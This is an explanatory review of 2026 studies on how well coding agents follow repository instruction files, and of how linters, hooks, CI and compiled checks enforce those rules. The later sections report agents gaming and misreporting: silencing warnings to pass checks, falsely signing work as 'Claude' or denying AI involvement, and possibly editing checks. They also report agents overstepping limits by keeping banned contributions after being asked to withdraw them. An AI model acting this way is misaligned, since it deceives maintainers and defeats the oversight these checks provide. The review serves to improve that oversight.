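The broadest evidence comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, a November 2026 study by Voria and colleagues. They compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those versions were in force, across 268 repositories. To do this, they turned each instruction into a small measuring script:

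1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It judged that 6,552 of them were explicit, called for a concrete action and left a trace in the files or the commit.
2. For each of these, a second model wrote ten scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it.
3. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two pairs and at least one other script largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 instructions.
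4. They ran each script on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commit.

The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions were near it. For 54.4% of instructions, agents complied in every applicable commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. Small samples explain part of this split, since the median instruction applied to only three commits and a quarter applied to one. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86.2% either always or never.

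Measurement errors could explain more of it. Voria and colleagues read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) did what the instruction required. The most common fault was to treat an example as the rule, such as requiring the exact file name that the instruction gave as an example. A script like that would fail almost every commit. Other errors could overstate compliance, since 62.3% of all accepted scripts reported compliance when the commit contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers tried to screen out such commits by file type, but a commit can change a Python file without touching anything the rule covers.

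Both kinds of error push measured compliance with an instruction towards the extremes, and more commits per instruction don't correct either. The paper calls its non-compliance figure a minimum, which seems too confident because the overly strict scripts count some compliant commits as violations.

Two differences persisted when the researchers excluded instructions with few applicable commits. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and Copilot followed its instructions more often than Claude Code did (66.0% against 52.2%). The comparison between tools doesn't adjust for differences in their projects' instructions, so it is weak evidence that Copilot follows instructions better. Instructions about the development process, such as how to format commits, had a mean compliance rate of only 34.0%, but that gap did not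 persist after the exclusion, and neither did Copilot's lead over Codex. The commits come from AIDev, so the agents date from 2025.

Newer models still break many rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checks for 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects, then ran four fairly inexpensive models in two harnesses on 500 issues. Agents given only the documentation's location and a request to read it broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Only 28.9% of these runs tried to open the documentation, and 12.6% obtained any of its text. Agents given all the rules in one local file still broke about 34%.

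The type of rule mattered a great deal. The table shows compliance in one of the harnesses, OpenHands, and leaves out rules for specialised changes, which seldom applied:

| Type of rule | Location of the rules only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit messages | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation in the code | 62.2% | 62.6% |
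| General code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents already follow most style rules, presumably because those rules match common practice. Rules for commit messages vary by project. Django requires an issue number, for example, while Flask forbids one. Writing such rules down in one place helps agents follow them a lot more. It helps much less with rules such as disclosing AI use, so a team that cares about those needs more than written instructions.

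### What each kind of check can catch

A check outside the model runs whether or not the model takes the rule into account. The main kinds differ in when they run and what evidence they have:

| Check | When it usually runs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter or formatter | After an edit or before a commit | Layout, naming patterns, forbidden imports | Whether a name is a good one |
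| Type checker | After an edit or before a commit | A value of the wrong kind | A wrong value of the right kind |
| Harness hook | During the agent's work | Commands, and steps done in the wrong order | Work done outside that harness |
| Tests in continuous integration | On each pull request | Behaviour, lists of dependencies | How the agent worked |
| Reviewer agent | After the code is written | Duplicated logic, poor design | An unpredictable share of everything |

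Linters come with hundreds of ready-made rules. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (2026) covers five common tools, whose checks include incorrect syntax, misused objects, contradictory logic, formatting and good practice. Flake8, one of the five, flags any variable named `l`, `O` or `I`. Dos Santos and colleagues found a whole section on matters such as two-space indentation and 80-character lines in the instruction file of Google's `adk-python` project. Linter rules could replace that section.

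A type checker checks that code passes each function the kind of value it expects. It can enforce a project's convention if the team designs types for that purpose. In the CSV export example, the function that names the file could accept only a `DisplayDate`, a type that `format_date` returns. The checker would then reject ordinary text from `date_to_text`. The agent could still label its own text as a `DisplayDate`, but a reviewer would easily spot that.

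A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop. *PaperAnchor* (2026), which describes a system for checking numbers in scientific papers, lists three such points in Claude Code: before a tool call, after it, and when the agent is about to end its turn. A hook that runs before a call can block it. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again, according to *YUL* (2026), a paper on securing the third-party software that agents install. A hook that runs after an edit can leave the edit in place and report any problems.

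Reporting a violation is usually better than blocking the edit, because an agent often needs several edits to complete a change and the code may break a rule until the last one. Blocking makes more sense for commands that are hard to undo or that the project never allows.

Hooks can also enforce rules about how the agent works. In the runs by Dang and colleagues that produced a working fix, 50.3% of violations happened while the agent was working and don't show in the finished code, such as committing without running the tests first. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a hook that reminds the agent to run the failing test before it submits a fix. The prompt already contained this rule, but the hook repeats it when the agent is about to submit without having run a test. The score rose from 62.5 to 72.5 on the tasks used to develop the hook, so the gain on other tasks may be smaller.

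Continuous integration is a service that runs a project's checks on every proposed change, whether a person or an agent wrote it and whatever tools they used. It also makes some process rules less important, because if the service runs the tests, it matters less whether the agent did. But it reports problems late, after the agent may have built more code on the mistake. A team can avoid that by running the same script as a hook for quick feedback and in continuous integration as the final check.

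### From a sentence to an error message

In the export example, AGENTS.md said to return errors as a JSON object with a code and a message, and the agent still wrote this in the third revision:

```python
return "The end date is before the start date.", 400
```

Status codes of 400 and above mean that a request failed. Flask, the project's web framework, sends JSON when a function returns a dictionary and plain text when it returns text. A script can therefore check a narrower version of the general rule about errors: no function may return text with a status of 400 or above.

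```python
import ast, sys

ADVICE = 'Return {"code": ..., "message": ...} instead. See "Errors" in AGENTS.md.'
found = False

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    with open(path) as file:
        tree = ast.parse(file.read())
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        match node:
            case ast.Return(value=ast.Tuple(elts=[
                ast.Constant(value=str()) | ast.JoinedStr(),
                ast.Constant(value=int(status)),
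            ])) if status >= 400:
                print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: error sent as plain text. {ADVICE}")
                found = True

sys.exit(found)
```

The script reads the structure of the code without running it. If a hook runs it after each edit, the agent receives a message like this within a second or so of making the mistake:

> app/orders/export.py:48: error sent as plain text. Return {"code": ..., "message": ...} instead. See "Errors" in AGENTS.md.

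The message gives the place, the problem and the remedy, so the agent doesn't have to search for any of them. (Harnesses differ in how a hook passes its output to the model, so the last line may need adjusting.)

Unlike a test based on the reviewer's comment, this script also covers errors in future code. But it checks less than the original sentence requires. It misses text that the agent first stores in a variable and JSON objects with no message. It would also raise a false alarm if an outside system needed a particular error as plain text.

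### Converting a whole instruction file into checks

Writing such scripts by hand takes time, so Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automated the process. It works like this:

1. A program splits the instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
2. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, source code, project structure, and design principles that need judgement.
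3. A coding agent writes a Python check for each rule in the first three groups. For a design principle, it writes instructions for a model to act as judge.
4. The checks run while the agent works. Wrapper scripts intercept forbidden commands, and other checks read the code. The agent receives an error that names the rule and the place. Design principles produce only warnings.

For example, the VS Code instruction file forbids the command `npm run compile`. If an agent tries to run it, the wrapper blocks the command, quotes the rule and directs the agent to the output of the normal build.

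Sharma tested the system on 300 issues from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. In one comparison group, the agent had the rules only in its prompt. In another, a second model reviewed each fix against the rules and sent back comments. The reviewing model and the compiled checks could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

| Result | Rules in the prompt | Reviewing model | Compiled checks |
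|---|---|---|---|
| Final fixes with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Reached the five-round limit | – | 28% | 10% |
| Median time per task | 185 seconds | 379 seconds | 240 seconds |

Sharma scored the fixes with the same checks that had given the agent feedback, so the 88.3% shows only that an agent can satisfy a check once it receives the error message. Whether the agent also followed the rule as a person would read it depends on how well the checks capture the rule. Sharma's figures also measure the share of fixes with no violations at all, so they aren't comparable with the compliance rates above.

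The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings. Real instruction files contain vaguer rules, which would be harder to convert.

The 50.3% for the reviewing model may not measure the same thing, because it matches the share of these fixes that satisfied the reviewing model itself. The paper reports 151 of 300 fixes and an average of 1.01 complaints for both measures, so it would be unwise to conclude that review by a model makes compliance worse.

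The rise in issues solved is more convincing, because the project's own tests determined which issues counted as solved. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain, since the reviewing model could also give five rounds of feedback but brought no improvement. At the least, the checks don't seem to have prevented the agent from solving issues.

### Requiring proof at each step

Zoro is a plugin that attaches the relevant rules to each step of a coding agent's plan (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ZORO*). Before the agent can mark a step as complete, it has to submit evidence that it followed every strict rule, such as the code concerned or a passing test. If any evidence is missing, the command to complete the step fails, and the error message lists the rules that still lack proof.

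The researchers tested it on nine substantial tasks in two web applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cline. Each task ran once in each of four set-ups:

| Set-up | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also attached to the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Proof also required | 80% | 77% |

Two software engineers independently graded the code and the conversations, so their grades are a better measure of compliance than a system's own checks. A rule counted as broken if the agent violated it even once in a session. The differences in completed features could be due to chance.

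More than half of the gain in rule-following came before the agent had to prove anything, mostly from attaching the rules to the plan. A team could do this manually by asking the agent to name the rules that apply to each step. The full system, which requires proof of everything, used about four times as many tokens as ordinary work.

Compliance rose most for rules about how the agent should work, from 35% to 87%, compared with 59% to 75% for rules about the code itself. The researchers suggest that an agent can pick up coding conventions from the surrounding code, but not rules such as "ask before you install a package." The exact percentages are uncertain because there were 36 sessions and the researchers wrote the rules themselves.

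### Telling the agent which rule it broke

The simplest form of enforcement is to send the agent one message after it finishes. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compared this with better-placed instructions, using 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules for AI-written contributions. Some projects require contributors to run certain checks or disclose that an AI wrote the code. Others ban AI-written contributions or require a person to do a particular step.

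Without help, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs. In one condition, the researchers copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md. In another, they let the agent finish, then sent one message naming any rule it had broken and asking for a correction. The table shows the share of runs that complied:

| Rule and agent | No help | Rule copied into AGENTS.md | After one message |
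|---|---|---|---|
| **Run the required checks** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 90% |
| **Disclose the use of AI** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 20% | 81% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 76% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% | 97% |
| **Make no AI contribution** | | | |
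| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 23% |

Copying the rule into the instruction file barely increased how often agents ran the required checks, while a single message telling the agent which rule it had broken nearly solved the problem. This is the clearest evidence that feedback about a specific violation works when written instructions don't. Most results come from 25 to 30 runs each, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are far larger. The message was always right about the violation, according to the study's own verdict. A real checker would make mistakes, so it would do somewhat worse.

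Most agents, however, kept work that broke a ban, even when the message quoted the ban and asked them to withdraw the work. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents readily follow instructions that add to their work but resist those that would undo it. In 37 unaided runs, no agent left a step to a person when the rules required it.

Any rule that ends with "stop and ask" may fail in the same way, including the one suggested earlier about new packages for the export. The situations differ because stopping before an installation doesn't mean discarding finished work. Still, a team that needs the agent to stop should make the harness or the merge process stop it. In the export example, a test on `requirements.txt` does this for packages by blocking the merge.

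### A second agent as reviewer

Some conventions can be checked only by having a person or another model read the code. Another model might notice, for example, that `date_to_text` does the same job as `format_date`. There is little evidence that such reviews help, and most of it concerns whether the code works rather than whether it follows conventions.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* includes a small comparison on 44 software issues. The original fixes solved 33 issues. The total was 32 after an ordinary review by a model, which took about 10 minutes on average, and 33 after a review guided by written procedures, which took about 14. The reviewing model in Sharma's experiment didn't increase the number of issues solved either.

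Using several specialised reviewers instead of one doesn't seem to help much. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared a system of 18 reviewers, each responsible for one aspect of quality, with a single reviewer that received all their instructions in one prompt. It also compared single and multiple reviewers that could use tools. The single reviewers did about as well or better and cost less. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and other models judged most of the results, so the comparison may not hold for current models. The results are still a good reason to start with a single reviewer.

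None of these experiments counted how many broken conventions a reviewer agent finds. A cautious way to use one is to open a fresh session, give it only the changes and the rules that no script covers, and have it name the rule and the line for each problem. A person can then decide which findings to send back. Sending all of them automatically risks unnecessary changes to working code, and in Sharma's experiment it often led to repeated rounds that never satisfied the reviewing model.

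### False alarms

Automatic checks are wrong fairly often, especially if a model wrote them. Sharma ran the compiled checks on the projects' existing code, which produced 5,435 alarms, and had people examine 384 of them. About 83% were real violations, and the rest were false alarms. Some false alarms occur because the system interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if whoever wrote the rule meant it for only one folder.

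Dang and colleagues' checks had a similar problem. Two experienced engineers accepted 87.2% of 150 sampled checks, but the researchers found that 64% of all the checks only approximate their rule.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often agents break the rule. Suppose a check catches every violation but flags 2% of correct code. If agents break the rule in 100 of 1,000 cases, the check raises 100 correct alarms and 18 false ones. If they break it in only 10 cases, it raises 10 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. A check that was useful with an older model can therefore raise mostly false alarms with a newer model that breaks the rule less often.

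*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an extreme case of false alarms. Four agents worked on small web applications, and automatic checks for certain bugs flagged 31 places in their code. All 31 flags were wrong, because the agents had written no bugs of those kinds.

False alarms do more harm when a coding agent receives them than when a person does. A developer can ignore a silly warning, but an agent may rewrite correct code to get rid of it. It makes sense to run a new check on the existing code first, and then have it issue only warnings for a week or two. If it keeps flagging code that reviewers accept, the team can fix or drop the check before it blocks anyone.

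### Upkeep

Each check adds code to maintain. The checks written for Dang and colleagues' benchmark average 43 lines, plus 21 lines of tests, so 50 rules would need over 3,000 lines at that rate. The checks are fast, and all of those for one run finished in about a fifth of a second.

When a convention changes, somebody has to update its check too. An outdated check is worse than an outdated written instruction because it forces the agent to follow the old convention. Sharma's system reduces this work by linking each check to the text it came from, so when someone edits one section of the instruction file, the system regenerates only the checks for that section. People can read and correct the checks before using them.

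A new hook can also break something that used to work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, cites researchers who studied this problem by testing each change to the harness against earlier behaviour. A team with only a few hooks can do the same on a small scale by rerunning two or three old tasks after adding each new hook.

### Passing a check without serving its purpose

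An agent can make an error message disappear without fixing the problem. Most code-analysis tools let programmers silence warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system that handles such warnings automatically, silences those it classifies as false. In the Java tool it uses, the comment `//NOSONAR` hides every warning on a line. A coding agent that has to pass a check could add the same comment to a line with a real fault.

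Yang and colleagues found a worse example in projects that required agents to disclose AI use. Some agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek signed their work as "Claude", another company's model. Others ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. A script that checked only for the presence of a disclosure would have accepted the work signed "Claude". The harness should add the disclosure itself, since it has the name of the model it is running.

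When a rule goes wrong, the cause is often loose wording. A participant in the user study of Zoro had a rule against showing personal information to users. The agent left out the `customer_uuid` field because it treated the customer's identification number as personal information. The participant fixed this by listing what counted as personal. Participants in the study refined 13 rules that had gone wrong in a first task, and 12 of them worked in the second.

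Enforcing one rule can also mean breaking another. Dhuri's instruction file told agents to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, but also to do exactly what the task asked, and on these tasks the two rules conflicted. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex, added the keys, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The hidden tests reflected Dhuri's view that the task should come first. An automatic check for the keys would have pushed the other three agents towards the same result.

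A few precautions make it harder for an agent to pass a check without following the convention, whether on purpose or by accident. Continuous integration can reject new comments that silence a warning unless they include a reason, which a reviewer can then judge. A person should approve any change to the checks, or the agent could pass by editing them. It also helps to state the rule's purpose in the error message. For example, an agent told that the company wants fewer packages to maintain should be less likely to copy a library's source code into the project to get past the test on `requirements.txt`.

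### What to leave to people

Many rules can't be turned into scripts. Of the 1,759 rules that Dang and colleagues took from project documentation, only 989 concerned something that an agent's run could show. They kept the 823 of these that were also mandatory. Voria and colleagues collected explicit, actionable instructions, and the model that sorted them classified about a quarter as leaving no trace in the files. In the sample that a person checked, the share was nearly half. "Run the linter" is a typical instruction that leaves no trace, though a hook could enforce it.

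Design rules are the hardest to automate. For example, VS Code's instructions forbid a component from directly using another component's stored settings, but a script can't easily determine which component a setting belongs to. Sharma's system uses a model to check such rules and issues only a warning, which seems right for rules that experienced developers might disagree about.

Automated checks are most worthwhile for rules that agents keep breaking, that a script can test with few false alarms, and that cause serious problems when broken. In the export example, the rules about packages and JSON errors qualify. The rule about `format_date` qualifies only in part. A script can flag any new call to `strftime` outside `app/utils/dates.py` for a reviewer, but the reviewer has to decide whether a date in a file name needs a different form.
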